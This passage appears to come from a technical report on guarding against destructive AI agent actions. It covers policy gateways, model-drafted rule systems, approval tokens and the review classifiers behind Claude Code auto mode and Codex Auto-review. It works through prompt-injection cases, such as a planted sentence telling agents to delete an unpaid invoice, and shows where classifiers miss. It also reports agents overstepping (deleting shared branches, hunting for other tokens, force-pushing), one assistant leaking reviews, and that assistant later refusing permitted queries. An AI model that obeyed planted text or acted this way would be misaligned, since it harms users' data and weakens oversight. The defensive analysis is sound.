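With these rules, an agent can update a customer's address. It can't update the orders table or delete records in staging, because no rule permits either action. The "forbid" rule mentions only production. It matters if a colleague later permits deletions so that agents can tidy up staging, because calls that name production would still fail.

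The weak point is the word "production" in the call. The policy engine can rely on the caller's identity, which comes from a signed token, but AWS notes that the model supplies a tool's arguments. If the agent wrongly believes that a record is in staging and writes "staging", the prohibition doesn't apply. If the tool then connects to whichever database the argument names, it can at worst delete something in staging, but if it finds the record by its identifier alone, it deletes the production record.

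An optional argument creates a similar gap. The rule would first have to check whether the argument is present, and the prohibition would not apply to a call that omits it. If the tool treats a missing value as production, the agent could delete live records by leaving the field blank.

The team can avoid both problems by connecting production and staging to the gateway separately, as "ShopProd" and "ShopStaging". It can then forbid "ShopProd___delete_record" without any condition. The distinction between production and staging then depends on how an administrator set up the connections, not on an argument that the model could get wrong.

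A rule can't look up the record itself. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists what rules may refer to, and a team can't add new kinds of object, such as volumes or customers. So the earlier rule from Millstone and colleagues' model, which tested a volume's environment and creator in the hosting company's records, would not work here as written.

Mistakes in the rules are another risk, and AWS uses automated reasoning to look for some of them. Its analysis can prove that a rule never allows anything, or that it allows every call to a tool. It can also compare two versions of a set of rules. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The analysis reports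 that the new rule is more permissive, but it can't determine whether the team wanted that.

### Rules about earlier calls

Plain Cedar evaluates each call separately. Dogwood adds conditions on what has already happened in the same session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* describes how the policy engine records events for this purpose. A rule can require an earlier approval, cap the number of calls, or keep a running total under a limit. Rules can look back at most 24 hours.

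These conditions partly make up for the missing lookup. The shop could permit a deletion only if an earlier call had retrieved the same record and found it in staging:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopData___delete_record",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"ShopData___get_record"::response{
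      eventResource: resource,
      output.recordId: context.input.recordId,
      output.environment: "staging"
    }
};
```

The part in braces after "temporal" requires that the "get_record" tool has replied within the past hour with the same record number as the present call and "staging" as the environment. The environment now comes from the database rather than the model's guess. But the reply may be up to an hour old, and somebody could have moved the record to production since then. The "get_record" call also needs its own "permit" rule, because the engine doesn't record a refused call as a reply.

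The caller supplies the session ID, and a new session starts with an empty history. A rule that requires an earlier event will then deny the action, but a limit on repeated actions will start counting from zero. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a rule allows three transfers of funds in five minutes, and the same pattern could slow an agent that had started to clear out a mailbox. But a caller who opens a new session gets another three transfers, and AWS warns that the limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". The engine also counts events rather than people, so a rule that requires two approvals can't ensure that they come from two different managers.

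Dogwood is open source, but InfoQ (2026) reports that the published interpreter is meant for exploring and testing the language, not for production. A company that built its own version to run elsewhere would need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage. It would also have to protect the log, because a history of tool calls can contain sensitive data.

### A tool's own label

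Whoever writes rules for a gateway or a harness has to know which tools are destructive. One source of this information is the Model Context Protocol's optional tool annotations. "readOnlyHint" indicates whether a tool only reads data. If a tool can make changes, "destructiveHint" indicates whether it may destroy data or only adds to it. If a server omits these annotations, "readOnlyHint" defaults to false and "destructiveHint" to true, which are the cautious values.

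The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), requires software that connects to a server to treat the server's tool annotations as untrusted unless it trusts the server. Whoever writes a tool also writes its annotations, and the protocol does not check them against what the tool does. Even an honest developer can forget to update the annotations when a new version of the tool does more.

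While the protocol's designers were discussing annotations, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how anyone could use a flag that might be false. They compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Today, clients most often use these hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. A harness might run a trusted server's read-only tools without asking, but ask before running a destructive one.

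The two hints need different levels of trust. Acting on a false assurance that a tool is read-only can lose the user's data, while acting on a false warning that it is destructive only causes an unnecessary prompt. A cautious harness can therefore accept warnings from any server but assurances only from trusted servers.

In March 2026 the protocol's maintainers wrote that the annotations "aren't enforcement" and that a proposal whose value depends on a label being true belongs in the authorisation layer or a similar control. They also reported that many servers supply no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. AgentCore's rules can refer to a tool's name and arguments but not to these annotations, so its administrators have to identify the destructive tools themselves.

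### Checks inside the application

A label such as "read-only" also does not specify what the tool may reveal. Platonov and Turner (2026) describe in *Access control for AI agents on Rails* how their own company, the software consultancy Evil Martians, ran into this problem. Its internal application, Solaris, holds data on staffing, revenue and time off. Employees can question an assistant called Ocean, which writes SQL queries to find the answers. The query tool accepted any single SELECT and rejected commands that change data, so Ocean could not use it to destroy anything.

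Then the company moved its peer reviews into Solaris, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean had exposed them. Nobody was sure. The developers tested Ocean on demonstration data by asking, without any trickery, for all active review assignments, including the feedback and scores. Ocean supplied them and added a column of reviewers' names, which the request hadn't mentioned.

Solaris already had rules about who could read a review, but they applied only to requests made through its normal pages. Ocean's queries went straight to the database with the application's own privileges. Platonov and Turner call this a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

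They considered taking SQL away from Ocean, but employees valued it for questions nobody had foreseen. They also rejected separate permissions in the database, which would have duplicated rules already in the application. SQLite, the database they use, has no accounts for individual users anyway. Instead they extended the application's existing policies to declare which rows and columns Ocean may show the current user. For peer reviews, the rows are the user's own active assignments as a reviewer, and the columns include ID numbers and dates but not feedback or scores. A table without a declaration is closed to Ocean, so a new table doesn't become visible by accident.

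Before the tool runs a query, a parser lists every table the SQL refers to. If all those tables are fully open, the query runs and returns at most 500 rows. Otherwise the tool rejects the query and directs Ocean to a more limited tool, which accepts simple filters and applies the user's restrictions.

Like a shell filter, this check reads a command's text before it runs, but it is easier to do because SQL is far smaller than the range of programs a shell can start, and a query has to name the tables or views it uses. One limit is that the parser follows PostgreSQL's grammar, so the developers restrict Ocean to a tested set of features that PostgreSQL and SQLite share. Another is that in many databases, a SELECT can call a stored function that changes data. Solaris's application code also blocks writes while the tool is running.

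When the developers repeated the test, Ocean returned two assignments without the feedback or scores. It also became too cautious. When asked for "all reviews in the company happening now", it replied that it had no tool for that, although the user was entitled to see some of those reviews. The developers fixed this by changing the prompt, not the access rules. The company now has 14 tests designed to make Ocean leak data or choose the wrong tool. Platonov and Turner give no pass rates, and their evidence comes from one internal application.

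The same design would suit deletion, though Ocean doesn't delete anything. The shop's application could declare that an agent may delete a customer record only if it is a duplicate with no unpaid orders. The application can check both conditions and delete the record in one transaction, a group of database steps that either all take effect or all fail. With suitable locking, nobody can change the record between the check and the deletion, whereas the Dogwood rule allows an hour in which someone could.

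The database can add rules that apply to everyone. If its designers have linked orders to customers, it can block the deletion of any customer who still has orders, whether the request comes from an agent, the website or an administrator. Designers can instead set the link so that deleting a customer also deletes the orders. The text of the command is the same in both cases, so a gateway cannot use it to determine which setting the database uses.

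Putting checks in the applications takes a lot of work, however, because a company with 40 applications would need them in all 40. AWS also argues that security rules scattered across many tools and services become hard to audit and manage. A gateway is therefore a better place for a broad prohibition, such as one on deleting anything in production. A rule that depends on the record itself, like the one about unpaid orders, belongs in the application.

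## Who writes the rules for a particular task?

The gateway rules in the shop example apply to every task. The shop's security team can forbid deletions in production, but it can't know in advance that an accountant will want an agent to delete one duplicate invoice. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) write in *Progent* that a policy loose enough for every task is too broad to block attacks, while one that fits a single task is too narrow for any other. A person could write new rules for each request, but that would often take longer than doing the task by hand.

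Several recent systems therefore have a language model write some of the rules. This creates a new risk from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. If the model that writes the rules reads the same text, the attacker may be able to change the rules too. The security of the rules thus depends on what their writer is allowed to read, as well as on who or what the writer is.

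### Rules drafted for each request

Progent is an early example, and later papers often compare their systems with it. Before the agent starts, a model drafts a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Each rule in the policy names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against the rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.

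In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list requires the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the policy has to be expanded to allow those actions. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the program blocks that call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

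The model also drafts updates to the policy as results come in, and at that point it does read untrusted text. Progent limits the damage by comparing the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks whether each update would allow a new call. Any update that would do so needs approval from a person or from a setting that somebody chose earlier. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow unnoticed, even if planted text has misled the model. Only 6% of the updates in one set of tests needed approval.

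In their main tests, however, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates they report must therefore come mainly from the model's drafting. The first policy alone, written before the model had read anything untrusted, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, and updates lowered it to 1.0%.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) restricts the drafting model further, letting it read only the user's request and a list of tools that the operator has reviewed. The model never reads descriptions supplied by a tool's provider, since an attacker can plant instructions there too. It uses the request and the list to write a set of capabilities. Each capability names a tool and a kind of effect (such as "DELETE"), limits the number of uses, and specifies where each sensitive argument must come from. An argument may have to match an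 exact value in the request or in a trusted record, or come from a particular field in another tool's output.

The limits on arguments are there because an attacker can misuse a tool that the task already requires. If the user has asked for a payment, planted text can change the recipient while leaving the tool and the amount the same. A list of permitted tools wouldn't stop that. When Li and colleagues removed the argument checks in one test, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

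A model that has seen only the request will miss some steps the work turns out to need. ToolFence sends a call that no capability covers to a separate model, which can approve an addition. Without this review, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence. But an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewer may then grant too much.

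### "Delete the duplicate invoice"

Suppose the accountant writes, "Delete the duplicate invoice for Harlow." The shop has billed Harlow, a customer, twice for one order, as INV-2041 and INV-2058. Harlow also owes money on an older invoice, INV-1990. Someone at Harlow has typed a sentence into the customer reference field telling any AI agent to delete INV-1990.

Before the agent opens any invoice, ToolFence's drafting model might produce these two capabilities, written here in simplified form:

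```
tool:        list_invoices
effect:      READ
customer:    "Harlow", as in the request

tool:        delete_invoice
effect:      DELETE
invoice_id:  from the "id" field of a list_invoices result
uses:        1
```

The agent lists Harlow's invoices and asks to delete INV-2058. The checking program finds that number in the "id" field of the listing, reserves the single use and lets the call through. Any further deletion would fail because no uses are left. The agent couldn't delete another customer's invoice either, because that invoice's number isn't in the listing.

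But INV-1990 is also in the listing. If the planted sentence leads the agent to delete INV-1990 first, the call meets every condition, because nothing in the capability defines "duplicate". The accountant could close this gap by naming INV-2058 in the request, which would let ToolFence require that exact value.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that would treat the same request differently. Its operator sets the rules before any task begins, and no model rewrites them afterwards. The rules can still depend on the task, because FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language that can follow these links back to their origin.

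One of the rules that Palumbo and colleagues tested concerns the kind of effect:

```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a), EffectKind(a, k), not ConsentGivenFor(k).
```

This rule denies an action a if it has an effect of kind k, such as deletion, and the user hasn't asked for that kind of effect. The test for consent uses only the user's original request, so a sentence in an invoice can't count as consent.

A second rule limits what the agent may delete once the user has consented to a deletion. The target must be named by the user, appear in records the operator maintains, or be the item the user's description identifies. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE determines from the listing which file is largest and requires the agent's call to name it. Once the agent has deleted that file, a new listing will show another file as the largest, so a further rule denies a deletion if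 any listing so far points to a different file.

The accountant's request passes the consent rule. But she didn't give the invoice number, and the published selection rule seems to handle only the highest or lowest value in a field, such as the largest size. "Duplicate" is neither, so FORGE would refuse to delete INV-2058 as well as INV-1990. The shop could treat its own invoice list as a trusted record, but that would make every invoice on it a permitted target. It would be better to add a criterion, such as the later of two invoices with the same customer, order number and amount.

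So ToolFence would probably complete the task, with some risk of deleting the wrong invoice, while FORGE would refuse until somebody had defined what counts as a duplicate. Writing that definition takes some knowledge of the business. For example, if Harlow has already paid the later invoice, the shop should presumably keep that one and delete the other.

### Rules fixed in advance

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the rules beforehand, but a model drafts them. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 drafted them over ten rounds from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and records of failures. A solver searched the drafts for any case where the rules would allow something that a list of safety requirements forbids. People reviewed the resulting rules and then froze them.

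While the agent works, ActGov uses a model only to fill in a form about each proposed call. Each field, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, has a fixed set of possible answers. A program then applies the rules to the completed form. Because the model doesn't approve calls, planted text can't persuade it to approve one, but the text could still cause a wrong entry. If the model wrongly recorded INV-1990 as a number supplied by the accountant, even a sound rule might allow the agent to delete it.

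ActGov saves people from writing rules for every task, but rules drafted for one set of tasks can work badly on another. With no defence, an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of the tasks in a benchmark called AgentDyn. With rules drafted for AgentDyn, it completed 60.0%. With rules drafted for another benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks. An organisation would probably have to repeat the drafting whenever its agents took on a new kind of work.

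In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) have application developers write the rules and don't try to infer what the user wants. For each kind of task, a developer writes a contract that lists the permitted actions, the resources they may affect and how many times each may happen. A call must satisfy both the user's list and the application's, which sets an upper limit much like a data owner's policy. The program deducts a use before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails.

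Even a short contract can go wrong when somebody edits it. In one example, an agent may delete A and B once each, and the contract lists the permission for B before the permission for A. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either object, which seems only to give the agent more freedom. But the program always uses the first permission that fits. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, which the task allows. It can instead delete A a second time, which the task forbids.

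Agenra can check a proposed edit for this kind of lost workflow. Of 51 test edits, it certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, adding a second permission to delete A preserves every workflow but also lets the agent delete A twice.

Many organisations already have rules in their written procedures. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to turn a company's customer-service policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting confirmation. The researchers checked the graphs by hand. After each customer message, a second model determines which steps are complete and gives the agent its next instruction. A tool that changes data is supposed to stay blocked until the earlier steps are complete.

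The version of this lock that Kang and colleagues tested is weak. It stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call succeeds. The agent also carries on if the checking model fails with an error. Kang and colleagues call the system advisory and suggest persistent blocking for stricter uses, which would surely include irreversible deletion.

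| System | Who or what writes the rules | What the writer reads | What checks a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each task | The request and the tools, then results as they arrive | A program |
| ToolFence | A model, for each request | The request and a reviewed list of tools | A program, with a second model for missing steps |
| FORGE | People, or a model translating their text, in advance | The organisation's policy | A program that can trace earlier events |
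| ActGov | A model, with human review, in advance | Tool descriptions, sample tasks and failures | A program, using facts that a model extracts |
| Agenra | Developers, for each kind of task | The requirements of the task | A program with machine-checked proofs |
| PolicyGuide | A model, with human review, in advance | The company's policy and the tools | A model |

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

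Four of the six systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. The table gives one main result for each system, first without the system and then with it.

| System | Test and agent's model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Maintained |
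| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| Agenra | Sending a report, Qwen | 15 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 |
| PolicyGuide | Airline customer service, GPT 5.4 | 20.0% → 8.7% | 46% → 62% (successful in all four tries) |

These rows can't serve as a ranking. In the AgentDojo rows, between 6.1% and 39.9% of attacks on the undefended agents succeeded, partly because the researchers used different models and attacks. In FORGE's row, both agents also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Without it, 25.2% of attacks on the undefended agent succeeded.

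The systems differ more in how much work they prevent. FORGE stopped its agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Its refusals often ended the job, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of the 151 harmless runs that included a refusal. ToolFence prevented little work by comparison, perhaps because its limits come from the request itself and a reviewer can add to them.

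Zhang and colleagues ran Progent and ActGov on the same tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, Progent's agent completed 81.6% of tasks and ActGov's 75.5%. On AgentDyn, where agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties and change their plans, Progent's agent completed 21.7% and ActGov's 60.0%. Zhang and colleagues developed ActGov, and its rules had the advantage of using half the benchmark's attack cases as training material. Still, the results suggest that drafting rules from the request works best when most of the steps are clear from the request.

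ToolFence was less effective against long attacks. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads planted instructions over many records, 29.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded, down from 76.3%. Agenra stopped all the fixed attacks in its trial with Qwen, but so did a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand. In further GitHub trials with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials can't show any benefit.

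In customer service, rules sometimes helped agents complete more tasks. PolicyGuide's largest gain was in telecom support, where the share of tasks that succeeded in all four tries rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. In retail, the gain was under two percentage points and not statistically significant. FORGE raised average success on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. Blocking a wrong change and explaining why can help the agent succeed, because a task in these tests counts as a success only if the agent makes the right changes to the records. PolicyGuide's attack figure comes from a separate test in which simulated customers lied about their eligibility.

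None of the six papers reports a separate score for deletion. Shi and colleagues list erasing data among the harms an attacker could cause, and Li and colleagues list deleting a file, but their attack rates combine all kinds of harm. FORGE has explicit rules for deletion, and its airline tests include cancelling reservations. Agenra's deletion examples come from simulated workflows, while its trials with live agents involved banking, GitHub tasks and sending reports. PolicyGuide's tests covered changes to bookings, orders and phone plans.

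The attack tests also leave out damage that happens without an attacker, even though most of the model's failures in the public reports of file misuse were of this kind. A low attack rate doesn't measure how often a system would stop an agent that had misunderstood which invoice to delete.

### What a proof about the checker leaves out

Agenra has the strongest formal backing of the six. The program that checks its calls has proofs in Lean showing, for example, that an agent can't exceed the limit on a permission and that both lists cover every effect the program allows. The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time, and they don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the tools. They show only that the program follows the rules it is given.

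Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues ran into this limit. In their main example, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report to a colleague named Alice. The original policy required the message to be public and the recipient to be Alice. When the researchers replayed calls that agents had proposed in the trials, five passed this policy although their text didn't come from the report's public part. The checker had applied the policy correctly, but the policy had no rule about where the text should come from. The researchers then required it to come from the tool that extracts the public fields. An agent could still run an attacker's text through that tool, and preventing that took another rule.

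A mistaken description of a tool can cause similar harm. In another Agenra test, a developer's declaration for a batch tool left out some of the tool's effects. The checker found that the declared effects were acceptable under the contract and let through an undeclared deletion.

The other guarantees have similar limits. Progent's guarantee covers only changes made after the first policy. If the drafting model answers the accountant's request with a policy that allows "delete_invoice" with any number, every later policy could be narrower in some other respect and still let the agent delete all the shop's invoices. ActGov's solver can find conflicts only with safety requirements that somebody has written down. In three of FORGE's runs, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had set a maximum price, but the rules had no way to check a hotel against it.

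FORGE can also use a model to translate a written policy into Datalog, but the model may drop a condition or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement in the text has a rule and every rule is based on a requirement in the text. This can catch a bad translation, but it can't reveal a requirement the organisation forgot to write down.

The user's request may also be wrong. In one of ToolFence's tests, all five harmful calls that got past the full set of checks came from a single task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The check on the number's origin passed because the number was in the request. Similarly, if someone from Harlow phoned the accountant and convinced her that INV-1990 was the duplicate, she might ask the agent to delete it by number, and ToolFence would authorise the deletion.

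## Who decides when no fixed rule settles the matter?

When the accountant asks an agent to delete "the duplicate invoice for Harlow", a rule can limit the agent to Harlow's invoices, but someone still has to decide which one is the duplicate. A policy layer can hold the deletion until then. In coding harnesses, the user used to make such decisions by answering a prompt before each risky command. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a second language model that can answer most of these prompts instead.

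### What an approval has to cover

Suppose the accountant sees a request to delete INV-2058 and clicks "approve". If the system records only the click, the agent could use that approval to delete INV-1990, or some other record next week. Online banks have a similar problem with malware that changes a payment while the customer is confirming it. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a nonprofit software-security group, therefore advises banks to show customers the important details of what they are approving. Each approval should cover one operation and expire after a limited time. Any change to the details should cancel it, and the server should check it again just before execution. European payment rules, in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, also require an approval code specific to the amount and the payee.

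*Approval Laundering* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents, with a token that ties an approval to seven facts:

token = HMAC_k(principal, agent, session, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry)

SHA-256 turns the arguments into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. HMAC then uses a secret key to make a fingerprint of the whole list, called a token, which an agent without the key can't forge. A server keeps the token, recomputes it from the details of the call, and lets the call run only if the two match, so an approval to delete INV-2058 can't be used to delete INV-1990.

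The list has no separate field for the approver, who may not be the person the agent works for. A company might let accountants request deletions but allow only the finance manager to approve them. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, also record the reviewer's identity and credentials, the evidence they saw and the policy version in force. They argue that a log entry such as "Alice approved" can't authorise anything, because it doesn't identify what Alice approved. In their design, a separate program compares the full record with the pending action and refuses the action if they don't match.

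That program must also be the only one with the credential. Before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub typically made it with her own login. Now the agent may hold the login while she reviews the change somewhere else, so the agent can go ahead without her. So far, Bindschaedler and colleagues have tested the design mainly by reconstructing approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. This is some evidence that the records are practical to keep, but it doesn't show that they prevent damage in a live system.

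The right deadline depends on who has to answer. Ping Identity, which sells login software, gives a customer 180 seconds by default to confirm a transaction. An engineer on call may need the hour that Millstone and colleagues allow in their sample rule. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the complete call while waiting for an answer, lets the agent do other work, and later resumes the call with the same parameters. But the data can change during a long wait. If Harlow pays INV-2058 before the call resumes, the call to delete it still matches the one the accountant approved. The shop could guard against this by including a fingerprint of the invoice's contents in the approval.

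### Approval fatigue

None of this helps if the approver doesn't read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, though some of those rejections were probably about quality, not safety.

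Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the same habit among OpenAI's own staff in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do.

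Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in actual products likewise show only a raw command on a single line.

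Fatigue also affects people who review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers who assessed changes proposed by more than one coding agent. Their approval rates rose over time by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the agent. The similar rise across three agents suggests that the reviewers changed rather than the code, although the sample was too small to rule out improvements in the code. Earlier research, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises, found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

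*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, advises vendors against learning a user's preferences from her clicks and no longer asking about commands she always allows, since repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. An owner who has allowed fifty deletions therefore hasn't necessarily authorised the next one.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a language model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions such as the configuration for US health data. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, an action goes through these steps:

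1. The harness immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and commands that the user's own narrow rules allow. It sets aside very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. The first stage answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
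4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

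The classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as irreversible destruction and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. It is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the user may have wanted to delete only the copies on her own machine. It is also meant to stop an agent that hits a login error and starts searching for other tokens, as the PocketOS agent did.

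The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or other text. An agent trying to finish a task might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it, and a classifier that received this text could allow the deletion. Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught less overreach when it received both the agent's text and the tool results. It caught the most when Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

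This causes a problem when the agent identifies a target by ID. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list of the user's jobs from one the agent made up.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by mistake, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them.

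In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request was relevant to the action but didn't authorise that much damage. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct the error, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

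With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In August, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

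Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode would have allowed. Another 110 got past both. If these testers, who were clicking through prompts, had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own systems. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm them, and they knew they were being evaluated. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas in doubtful cases the answer depends on what the user wants. Anthropic paid for the study, which concerned its own product. The study reported no rate of false blocks for the same sessions, and a classifier that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March makes it unlikely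 that the classifier did this, but that figure came from other data. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to attribute entirely to the setting, and the decline over a session is consistent with the older research on warnings.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. These users were at least working on their own projects, but nobody assigned them to a mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions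 more readily in one mode, that mode's percentage would be lower.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when these models ran without the extra safeguards, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

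### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox and asks for permission when a command needs to go outside it. According to OpenAI, the user answers these requests by default but can hand them to a second Codex agent through a feature called Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its use inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

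The reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's updates to the user, and tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. This lets it find out whose job "abc123" is, but also exposes it to planted text.

A user can overrule a refusal, and the override meets several of the requirements for a valid approval. It covers a single retry of the exact action in the same context. The reviewer still checks the action again and can refuse it if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

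In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, including irreversible operations. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's result on 52 real cases, since synthetic examples may be easier to recognise. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that they don't expect such systems to give firm guarantees. Actions inside the sandbox also never reach the reviewer.

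### Independent tests

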